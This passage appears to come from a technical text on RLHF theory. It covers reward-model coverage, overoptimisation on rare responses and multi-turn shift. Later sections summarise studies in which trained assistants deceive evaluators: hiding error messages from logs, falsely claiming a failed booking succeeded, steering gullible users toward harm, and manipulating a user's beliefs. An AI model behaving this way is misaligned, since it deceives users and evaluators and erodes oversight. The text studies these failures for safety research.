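The coverage coefficient comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of records without trying new actions. Researchers there call such measures concentrability coefficients. According to *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), Rémi Munos introduced the first version in 2003, and Chen and Jiang gave a formal argument in 2019 that some limit on the mismatch is necessary.

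The coefficient is commonly defined, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), as the largest ratio between the probability of a state and action under the policy and their probability in the data. This corresponds to uniform coverage. In the workshop whose owner always repaired worn machines, the records contain no day on which a worn machine ran, so the coefficient of the always-run policy is infinite. The concept remains in standard use. In *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025), for example, a worst-case ratio of this kind multiplies the estimation error.

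Some theorems require good coverage of every policy that the algorithm might consider, which is hopeless given how many responses a language model can produce. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses single-policy concentrability, which requires good coverage only of the policy one wants to compete with.

Another version of the coefficient takes generalisation into account. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines it as the largest factor by which mean squared error can grow between the data and the target policy, across all models the learning method could produce. For a single turn, the error is e. If these models always make similar errors on similar responses, the factor can be small even when every string the policy writes is new.

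Suppose again that 30% of the recorded answers to the medicine question advise against taking both products. A policy that always gives this advice in new words has an enormous coefficient if each string counts as a separate action. But if the reward model makes the same error on every wording of the same advice, only the type of response matters, and the coefficient is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. The error term is then at most 0.018 in the running example. This bound would no longer hold if the reward model failed to detect a small change in wording that reversed the advice.

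### Why a well-fitted reward can still mislead

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of a response. For a language model, the features could be its internal representation just before the last layer, and only the weights would be learned. They prove that the usual training method recovers the weights more accurately as the number of comparisons grows, when the error is measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. They also show that the policy maximising the learned reward can remain bad however many comparisons there are.

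Their counterexample has four responses and, in simplified form, two unknown weights, u = −1 and v = 0.1. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Formula for the reward | True reward | Learned reward after an unlucky judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + v | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | u | −1 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | v | 0.1 | 0.1 |

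Responses 1 and 2 differ only by v, so the many comparisons between them determine v accurately. Only one comparison, between responses 2 and 3, contains information about u. The judge should prefer response 3, but under the Bradley–Terry model has a 27% chance of choosing response 2. If that happens, the training method makes u as large as its limits allow, and the best policy under the learned reward writes response 1 instead of response 4, which lowers the true reward by 1 point. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

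The wrong value of u barely affects the average error. With 10,000 comparisons, it adds only about 0.00006 to the comparison loss. Response 4 never appears in the data, but its features are very well covered because its reward depends only on v. The reward of response 1 also depends on u, and its coverage coefficient grows in proportion to n. Since the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the product of the two stays roughly constant, and so does the bound on the loss.

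The example depends on the dataset containing only one informative comparison, however large it grows. If 1% of the comparisons involved responses 2 and 3, more data would correct u. Real datasets probably contain both situations, since more data of the usual kind improves the estimates for common types of response but may add nothing about others. On the same data, a pessimistic version of the method has regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

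Results for weighted sums of fixed features may not carry over to real reward models, which are neural networks that also learn their features. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but part of the bound then remains however much data one collects. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that the usual coverage assumptions rarely hold when there are many features. They use a weaker assumption, that the part of the feature space missing from the data shrinks as the dataset grows. Under this assumption, the regret on new prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. However, they also assume that the true reward is available during training, so their result does not cover errors in a learned reward.

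Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses during training also helps. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the total regret of simple reward maximisation then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds training lasts. But this limit can be high if the reference policy rarely writes the best response. Xie and colleagues construct a case with only two responses in which direct preference optimisation on fresh comparisons can fail for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with β. At β = 80, it can remain at least 0.125 below the best achievable penalised reward for about 11,000 rounds, because the policy may never try the better response in that time.

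## How rare responses turn a small error into a large loss

Once the policy has moved far enough from the data, the bound in the previous section no longer rules out even the largest possible loss. That alone doesn't make a large loss likely. The reason for concern is a separate argument about rare responses.

### The argument in steps

1. The test error is an average over the data distribution.
2. Many harmful responses are very rare in that distribution.
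3. A reward model can therefore overrate some of them at almost no cost in test error.
4. Optimisation makes a response more likely if its learned reward is high, even if the reward model has overrated it.
5. A low test error alone therefore does not show that the optimised policy is safe.

Test error is an average. Harmful responses are rare in the data partly because much of it comes from language models that developers have already trained to behave well. The large action space also contributes, because with an effective 10^43 responses to one history, almost any individual response is rare.

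If a learned reward overrates a set of responses by t points each, and those responses have a total probability of p, the mean squared error rises by only p × t², which is small when the responses are rare enough. Under the exponential tilt, the same error multiplies the probability of each of these responses, relative to correctly scored ones, by exp(βt). The effect on the policy therefore grows exponentially with t, while the test error grows only with its square.

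A low test error is compatible with both harmful and harmless policies, so it does not show whether a particular policy is harmful. One example of a harmful policy with a low test error is enough to establish this.

### One good response and many bad ones

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse such an example in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The example has one good response, which stands for any number of equally good ones, and K bad responses with a total probability of ε.

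| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good one | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| Each bad one | ε/K | −1 | m |

The reward model overrates every bad response by 1 + m points. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε(1 + m)², which is 0.00225 when ε = 0.001 and m = 0.5.

Developers would hardly notice the problem from the average loss and accuracy. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, these errors add about 0.0005 to the comparison loss and lower accuracy by about 0.09 percentage points. A test with 10,000 independent responses would contain about ten bad ones, so someone who read the individual errors might spot the pattern.

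The next table shows the results of the exponential tilt with this reward model. The average overrating is the learned reward minus the true reward, averaged over the policy's own responses. The last column is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on this average from the previous section, √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error).

| β | Share of bad responses | Average true reward | Coverage coefficient | Average overrating | Bound |
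|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −0.001 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 13% | −0.13 | 17.5 | 0.194 | 0.198 |
| 14 | 52% | −0.52 | 274 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| 20 | 96% | −0.96 | 915 | 1.435 | 1.435 |

The bound is about 30 times too high for the reference policy (β = 0) but almost exact at β = 20. It is exact when each response's error is proportional to the change in that response's probability, and the tilt at β = 20 nearly meets this condition. The tilt makes the bad responses, which the reward model overrates by 1.5 points, 957 times as likely as before, and it makes the good response, which has no error, much rarer.

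Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever one appears among the N draws. This happens 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

### Which errors do the damage

Overrating a bad response is harmful only if the response ends up with a higher score than the good ones. Suppose the learned reward of the bad responses were −0.1 instead of 0.5. The reward model would still overrate them by 0.9 points, but the tilt at β = 20 would reduce their total probability from 0.1% to 0.014%.

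More generally, the errors that matter most are those among the responses with the highest learned rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove this for a simple case. The learned reward depends only on the true reward, and over the reference policy's responses both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If g(u) is the true reward of the responses whose learned reward is u, the tilted policy has an average true reward of

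∫ g(u) exp(βu) du / ∫ exp(βu) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

The weight exp(βu) is largest where the learned reward is highest. The effect is clear from two reward models that each misplace 1% of responses and rank the others correctly. The first gives the worst 1% the highest scores, and the second gives the best 1% the lowest scores. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0099. At β = 200, the policy's average true reward is 0.14 under the first model and 0.985 under the second.

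In this setting the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy depends only on β and is 4.3 nats in both cases. Developers who monitored only the divergence and the learned reward could not tell the good outcome from the bad one.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward model can misgrade most responses and still be nearly as useful as a perfect one if it ranks the top 10% correctly. But the reference policy rarely produces these top responses, so an ordinary dataset contains few of them.

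### How many labels it takes to correct the errors

The test error, the tilt and best-of-N depend only on the total probability of the bad responses, not on their number, K. K matters once developers try to correct the reward model.

Suppose experts label n responses, drawn independently from some distribution, with their true rewards. Developers replace the learned reward with the true one for those responses only, then optimise the policy against the corrected reward model. The tilt now suppresses the labelled bad responses, but unlabelled bad responses keep their inflated scores.

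If the labelled responses come from the reference policy, each draw has a probability of ε/K of being a particular bad response. The expected number of bad responses without a label after n draws is

K (1 − ε/K)^n ≈ K exp(−nε/K)

which falls to 1 at about n = (K/ε) log K. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a complete set.

With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 6.9 million labels. After 2 million labels, about 135 bad responses would, on average, still have no label, and at β = 20 the policy would write one of them 75% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the number of unlabelled bad responses is unlikely to fall below half its expected value.

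Missing even one bad response can matter if the optimisation is strong enough. If experts have labelled 999 of the 1,000 bad responses, the policy writes the unlabelled one 2% of the time at β = 20 and 77% of the time at β = 30.

A better choice of responses to label considerably reduces the number of labels needed. The ideal distribution would produce only bad responses, each equally often. After n labels, the expected number of bad responses without a label would be K(1 − 1/K)^n, so about K log K labels would be enough, or 6,900 in the example. The theorem shows that no fixed distribution can do substantially better. Sampling from the reference policy takes 1/ε times as many labels, here 1,000 times, because most of its draws are good responses that need no correction.

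The logarithm arises because random draws repeat. Someone with a complete list of the bad responses could label each one once, using K labels. But even K labels are too many to collect if the bad responses include every wording of a piece of bad advice. With a billion wordings, random draws would require about 20 billion labels under the ideal distribution and 20 trillion under the reference policy. A large action space can therefore make it impossible to correct the errors one by one, though it does not increase the initial loss.

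In practice, nobody knows in advance which rare responses are bad. The discussion of remedies describes a sampling scheme that favours rare responses in general and matches the K log K rate in this model. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated it with four bad responses that the reward model overrated to different degrees. With one good response, 16 labels removed more than 90% of the regret. Removing that much took 32 labels with 5 good responses and 64 with 13, because the scheme also labels rare responses that turn out to be harmless. Most of a language model's rare responses are presumably harmless too, so a real search would probably need far more labels than K log K.

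### A worst case for best-of-N

The previous section showed that best-of-N overrates its chosen response by at most √(N × MSE) on average. Huang and colleagues prove that a loss of this size can occur. For any N above a fixed constant and any typical error up to 0.25, some combination of reference policy, true reward and reward model gives best-of-N a regret of at least √(N × MSE), up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses responses that the reference policy rarely writes but that appear among the samples when N is large.

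In a simplified version, bad responses have a total probability of 1/N and a true reward of −t, while all other responses have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the bad responses slightly above 0 and the rest at 0. Its mean squared error (MSE) is then about t²/N, so for a given MSE, t can be about √(N × MSE). At least one bad response appears among the N draws about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then picks a bad one. The regret is therefore about 0.63 × √(N × MSE).

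| N | Size of the error, t | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

The mean squared error is 0.0001 in every row. A policy that never writes the bad responses would have no regret, and its coverage coefficient would be barely above 1. The good responses are therefore easy to find in this example, and the whole loss comes from searching among rare ones. The comparison policy in Huang and colleagues' theorem also has a small coverage coefficient, of at most logarithmic size.

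Each row describes a different reward model, with errors on exactly the responses that best-of-N will select with that number of draws. For a fixed reward model, the regret would level off once N is large enough for a bad response to appear almost every time. So the theorem does not predict that best-of-N with a fixed reward model will keep getting worse as N grows.

### One label can correct many responses

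The large label counts above are based on the assumption that a label corrects only the response it is attached to. Real reward models generalise across wordings, which is a serious objection to those counts.

In the best case, one label corrects every wording of the same mistake, so K becomes the number of kinds of bad response, which may be small. With 10 kinds and ε = 0.001, developers would need about 23 labels under the ideal distribution but still about 23,000 under the reference policy, because generalisation reduces K but not 1/ε. Generalisation can make it practical to correct a mistake that someone has found, but it doesn't make the mistake easier to find. Even with only one kind of bad response, developers would have to label 1,000 of the reference policy's responses on average to find an example.

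Partial generalisation may not be enough either. Suppose a few labels correct the model's errors on 95% of the bad responses. The share of bad responses would fall from 13% to 0.7% at β = 10, but only from 96% to 52% at β = 20.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently reward models score different wordings by making 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses of RewardBench, the benchmark described earlier. Some changes were paraphrases by a language model. Others added typing errors, spaces around punctuation or irrelevant text, none of which should affect which response is better. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, though they were among the best on the original benchmark. In mathematics, the benchmark's correct answers always appeared in one format and the wrong ones in another. Swapping the formats lowered one model's accuracy from above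 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the format.

Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of their own reward model, one with the standard method and one with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost.

| Prompts | Paraphrases, standard training | Paraphrases, with penalty | Other changes, standard training | Other changes, with penalty |
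|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 |

With standard training, paraphrasing the prompts lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, so most of what the model had learned carried over to new wordings. The drop was largest for safety prompts, where consistency matters most for this argument. Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of change that the model had never seen, which is further evidence that labels generalise. But it lowered accuracy on the original wording by 2 to 6 points and did not improve accuracy on paraphrased reasoning problems.

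These figures may understate the number of reversals, because accuracy stays the same when one comparison changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. But some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, in which case a different score could be correct. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for reversals. The method finds the words that most affect a response's score, uses GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the reward model scores the other response higher. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model at first gave a higher score to an answer suggesting breathing exercises than to one expressing happiness that the user enjoyed drinking. After both answers were lightly reworded,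 it scored the second higher. Because the method keeps searching until it succeeds, the example shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are. Their existence matters more when an optimiser uses the reward model than when the model only grades ordinary text, because an optimiser also searches for high scores.

The same paper shows how generalisation can spread an error. The reward model's preference can reverse when the worse answer is given a sentence calling it helpful and safe, and the better answer a warning that it may be harmful. A false warning arguably does make an answer worse, but a reward model that gives extra points for a reassuring sentence gives them to every response that contains one. One mistaken association can therefore cause the model to overrate a billion responses, through the same generalisation that lets one label correct a billion wordings.

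### Possible errors and likely ones

Huang and colleagues construct a reward model that makes best-of-N fail, and Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that every bad response outranks the good one. Neither result shows how often ordinary training produces such a reward model. A reward model's mistakes might mostly be mild, or might mostly concern responses that score too low for the policy to learn to produce them.

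This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the question. A low test error cannot prove that training is safe, because the examples show that harmful cases remain possible even when the error is low. Deciding whether to go ahead with training, however, requires an estimate of how likely those cases are, and no worst-case theorem can provide one.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often optimising an imperfect reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The researchers used small artificial tasks, which were grids, trees and random Markov decision processes with at most a few hundred states and five actions. For each task, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the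 two in different proportions to get imperfect substitutes. They then optimised each substitute with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases.

A decline was therefore common but far from universal. The figure counts every decline, however small, and depends on how the researchers drew the rewards. The substitutes were random mixtures instead of models trained on data. We can therefore learn little about rare responses from these tasks, but they show that an imperfect reward can fail without anyone designing it to.

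Evidence about the errors of trained reward models is harder to obtain because nobody can score every possible response, except when responses are limited to a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response. Each vocabulary had between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Scoring every two-token response would take more than 16 billion scores per model.

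The ten models ranked the responses very differently, including some models from the same developer. All ten were among the better models on RewardBench, so a good benchmark score did not determine how a model rated most of these responses. Some disagreement is reasonable on a question of taste, but Christian and colleagues also found systematic errors, such as low scores for words that refer to minority groups. They suggest that training against harmful content may have caused this, since such words often appear in offensive text.

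They found that the reward models tended to overrate common tokens, which goes against the emphasis on rare responses. If the same holds for whole responses, some of the overrating will affect text that is well represented in the data, where a test can detect it. The safety argument requires only that some rare and harmful responses score above the good ones, even if most errors are on common responses.

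### How far an optimiser can reach

The exponential tilt raises the probability of a highly scored response however rare it is, but real training runs for a limited time and learns only from responses the policy generates. The theorem by Shang and colleagues described earlier shows the same limitation for a simplified policy. A response with a probability of 10^−43 will probably never affect training, whatever its score.

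The argument also holds with much less extreme numbers. Suppose developers test a reward model on 10,000 labelled responses, then train a policy on a million responses that it writes itself. A kind of response with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will probably be missing from the test, as shown earlier, but it will turn up about ten times in training, even if the policy's behaviour does not change. The worrying errors are therefore on kinds of response rare enough to be missing from the test but common enough to appear in training. In this example, those are responses with probabilities from about 1 in a million to 3 in 10,000. This range exists because the reward model scores responses automatically, so training can use many more of them than people can label.

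Training can also reach rarer responses in stages. For example, a harmful response might combine a very confident tone with an invented medical reference, each of which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the two occur independently, the combination has a probability of 1 in a million. But if the reward model gives extra points for the confident tone alone, training will first make that tone common. The combination then has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the policy will soon write it. If neither feature raises the score on its own, training has no such intermediate step, and the response remains hard to find.

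In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy far past its best point, and it wrote clearly bad responses with above-average scores for only about 1% of test prompts. A policy trained specifically to find such responses found them for every test prompt. The reward model's weaknesses were much more widespread than ordinary training revealed, and a stronger optimiser or a longer training run might find more of them.

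Of the methods discussed here, best-of-N can increase the probability of a rare response the least. If a harmful response has a 1 in a million chance of appearing in each draw, choosing the best of 16 draws would produce it in at most 16 of every million answers on average. That rate is acceptable for many purposes, but an assistant that gives 100 million answers could still produce the response up to 1,600 times.

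## What changes when the conversation has several turns

In the single-turn analysis, users supply the history and the policy supplies one response. Over a whole conversation, the assistant's early responses also affect which histories come later. Suppose 1% of the recorded first responses to the medicine question are a plain yes, and training raises this share to 60%. Conversations that continue after a plain yes become 60 times as common, so the reward model's errors in them count 60 times as much, even if the policy continues them exactly as the recorded assistants did.

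### Ratios multiply over the turns

Let D be the policy that produced the recorded conversations. Under another policy π, a conversation of K turns has the probability

P(u₁) × π(y₁ | x₁) × P(u₂ | x₁, y₁) × π(y₂ | x₂) × … × P(u_K | x_{K−1}, y_{K−1}) × π(y_K | x_K)

The probability under D is the same product with D in place of π. If the same users talk to both policies, dividing one product by the other cancels every factor that belongs to the user:

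P_π(conversation) / P_D(conversation) = π(y₁ | x₁) / D(y₁ | x₁) × … × π(y_K | x_K) / D(y_K | x_K)

If a policy uses only a tenth of the recorded responses at each turn, each response it writes is 10 times as likely as in the data. These ratios multiply across turns, so its five-turn conversations are 100,000 times as likely as in the data.

The one-turn bound on the average reward error, √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error), still applies at each turn, but the coefficient must now account for the conversation up to that point. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error of 0.0001 at every turn.

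| Turn | Coverage coefficient so far | Bound on the average error at this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 |

From the fourth turn on, the bound rules nothing out. The Kullback–Leibler divergences of the turns also add up. Each turn contributes log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so five turns contribute about 11.5 nats.

Standard RLHF takes its histories from a dataset, so during training only the last ratio differs from 1. Once users talk to the finished assistant, the history contains its own earlier responses, and any of the ratios can differ from 1. The policy causes this shift in the histories, so better prompt collection cannot correct it.

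Like the one-turn coefficient, the product is pessimistic because it treats every string as a separate action. Users often bring a conversation back to a common state, for example by asking the same follow-up question however the assistant worded its answer. If the reward model's errors depend only on the kinds of messages that came last, the relevant ratio may stop growing after a few turns.

However, the user's factors cancel only if the users are the same. Suppose half of a simulated user's replies are ones no real user would write, and the other half follow the same distribution as real users' replies. Moving the assistant to real users then multiplies the ratio by 2 for each user reply. The ratio is infinite for any conversation containing a reply that real users send but the simulator never does.

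### Errors add up

The error in the learned return is the sum of the errors at each turn. A reward model that overrates the policy's responses by 0.02 per turn therefore overrates a 20-turn conversation by 0.4. Optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates, so the errors cancel less than random errors would. With a discount factor γ, an average error of ε per turn adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ), however long the conversation.

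Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound for their method, which trains each response against a learned Q-value. If the learned value is within ε of the true one for every history and response, one round of training lowers the expected return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 appears because the learned value may overrate the new responses by ε and underrate the old ones by ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. A Kullback–Leibler penalty improves the guarantee, because the gain in learned value must then be at least as large as the penalty. But the theorem requires a small error on every possible response, and a low average test error doesn't show that this condition holds.

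### What the transcript leaves out

The process used so far treats hidden differences between users as chance. A fuller model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Here the state is the transcript together with the hidden facts about the user, z. The assistant sees the transcript and can infer from it how likely each value of z is. In the medicine example, the probability that the powder contains paracetamol is 70% after the opening question and close to 100% once the user has read the label.

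The history still works as a state for average outcomes. The reward of a response is then an average over the users who could have written this history:

r(x, y) = Σ_z P(z | x) r(x, y, z)

The −3.2 for the plain yes was such an average. If a policy sees only the transcript, its responses contain no further information about z. P(z | x) is therefore the same under every such policy, and the user's factors still cancel in the ratio above.

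This fails if whoever wrote the recorded responses knew more than the transcript shows. A pharmacist who could see the packet would say yes only to the 30% of users for whom it is safe. Every plain yes in the records would then earn a reward of 1, and a reward model could learn that value with no error on the data. An assistant that cannot see the packet would earn −3.2 on average with the same response.

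### Feedback from people who cannot see everything

Users and judges may also not know whether the advice is correct or what the assistant did in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever conversation has the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF then learns this perceived return instead of the true one.

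In the medicine example, suppose users rate the conversation when they leave, and are 99% sure that a plain, confident yes is correct. The perceived return of the plain yes is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.94. The label question has a perceived return of 0.9, equal to its true return, because users can check the label themselves. Training on these ratings therefore favours the plain yes, whose true return is −3.2. Held-out ratings would not reveal the problem, as with other systematic errors by judges.

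Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a policy can go wrong. Deceptive inflation means that, compared with the truly best policy, it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more and thereby raises its perceived return. Overjustification means that it reduces underestimation at a cost to the true return, for instance by spending so long proving that the work is good that less work gets done. They prove that if the evaluator's observations follow deterministically from what happened, and neither the truly best policy nor the one that looks best is optimal by the other's standard, the policy that looks best must do at least one of the two. The reason is an identity:

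perceived return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the truly best policy. Its perceived return minus its true return is therefore larger, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the user is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, the assistant learns to suppress error messages. In another example, the user is too suspicious of a silent log, and the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants.

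One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the learning method. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best action, while a method given those beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even this method can't distinguish outcomes that look identical to the evaluator. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so feedback shows only the average value of the two cases.

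The remedy also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs about everything that might have happened, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that evaluators judge a few features, such as whether an answer is correct, and add up the values of those features. Feedback then determines the true return if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. For example, if evaluators believe that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one is wrong, their feedback reveals only the combined value of confidence and correctness. Including some answers that they can check would separate the two. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations to model people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

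### Training on feedback from users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a language model directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained open model, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the assistant held conversations of one or two turns, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the assistant on the most strongly rated conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

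| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
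| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it outside the third situation. The booking case is a practical example of deceptive inflation, because the user cannot see that the tool failed.

In the first situation, it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some users do so and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were easily persuaded. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them and give them bad advice while advising the others properly. It could also do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. A test that averages over all users could easily miss the problem, since errors about 2% of users lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage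 points.

Two countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant then discouraged users from booking more often.

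The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour when the feedback rewards it, but it does not show how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues used no real users and designed the situations to make the problem likely. They also tried conversations of up to 10 turns and found no more harm than with one or two turns, a result they attribute to unstable training.

### When the conversation changes what the user wants

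So far, we have assumed that the true reward is fixed, even where nobody could observe it. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this assumption to control engineering, where a reward such as low energy use stays the same. But people's preferences drift, and a conversation can change them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where an assistant can change a person's preferences. The state includes the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each combination of these has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one combination to another. In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates the theories at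 −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at 100. If the assistant then does nothing, Bob returns to his original views.

The best policy depends on whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count at each step | Bob starts with his original views | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | Show theories, if there are at least three steps | Show theories |
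| Bob's at the start | Do nothing | Show theories |
| Bob's at the end | Show theories | Show theories |
| Both versions', each of which must prefer the policy to doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under the first rule, the total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the assistant gains from changing Bob's mind. Using the initial ratings prevents this, but it also means the assistant is always judged by what Bob believed at the start. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the third rule, because judges rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They compare eight rules and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

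Shorter planning does not solve the problem either. When the assistant plans over only one or two steps, the first rule gives it no reason to show Bob the theories. But clickbait brings immediate reward and reduces trust later, so only an assistant that plans further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which the person's preferences can change once, irreversibly. They prove that if the person's long-run average ratings are higher after the change than they could be without it, influence always becomes optimal under the first rule once the horizon is long enough.

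The error e = r̂ − r, and therefore the test error, is undefined until someone chooses a rule. A reward model that perfectly predicts people's ratings at each moment has no error under the first rule but may have a large one under the second. More data cannot settle which rule is right. Bob's example is extreme, and a user who asks about paracetamol would presumably have the same view of what a good answer is before and after the conversation. The choice of rule matters more in long conversations about health habits, politics or relationships.

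### Reward models for whole conversations

Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each history. This is harmless in a single turn, but not over several. Suppose a reward model adds 10 points to every response that follows a plain "yes" from the assistant. It still ranks the responses to each history correctly, so comparisons of final responses cannot reveal the mistake. But a policy that maximises the total learned reward would open with a plain "yes" to get the extra points. To rule this out, the data must compare conversations that diverge earlier.

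Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, report that standard datasets consist mostly of single turns, or of conversations that differ only in the last response. They generate pairs that differ over several turns. A language model continues part of a recorded conversation twice, playing both sides for up to five more turns. In the worse version, at every turn the assistant answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. This produced about 31,000 pairs, which they added to 73,000 ordinary ones.

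Li and colleagues then used reward models trained with and without the new pairs to choose the best of 2, 4 or 8 responses at each of three turns. A judge model preferred the conversations chosen by the reward model trained with the new pairs, and its advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests single turns, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. The evidence is weaker because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new training pairs, simulated the users and judged the results, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The test also applied only mild optimisation, since best-of-8 makes a response at most 8 times as likely, and three turns make a conversation at most 512 times as likely.

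Automatic judges are less reliable for whole conversations than for single turns. For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images, covering both single turns and whole conversations. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Some answers that scored well individually drifted away from what the user had asked for and left out important steps. The researchers also found that models of turn-by-turn preferences captured people's judgements better than models trained directly on verdicts about the whole conversation. Turn-level judgements are therefore easier to learn, but they can miss failures that appear only over several turns.

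### Training over whole conversations

Jiang and colleagues first released their method of training on learned Q-values in November 2025. They tested it over four rounds of 400 conversations, with a language model as the other negotiator. The single-turn baseline in the table used the same optimiser but ignored later turns. The scores are average returns on new scenarios, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn.

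| Negotiation | Before training | Single-turn training | With learned Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
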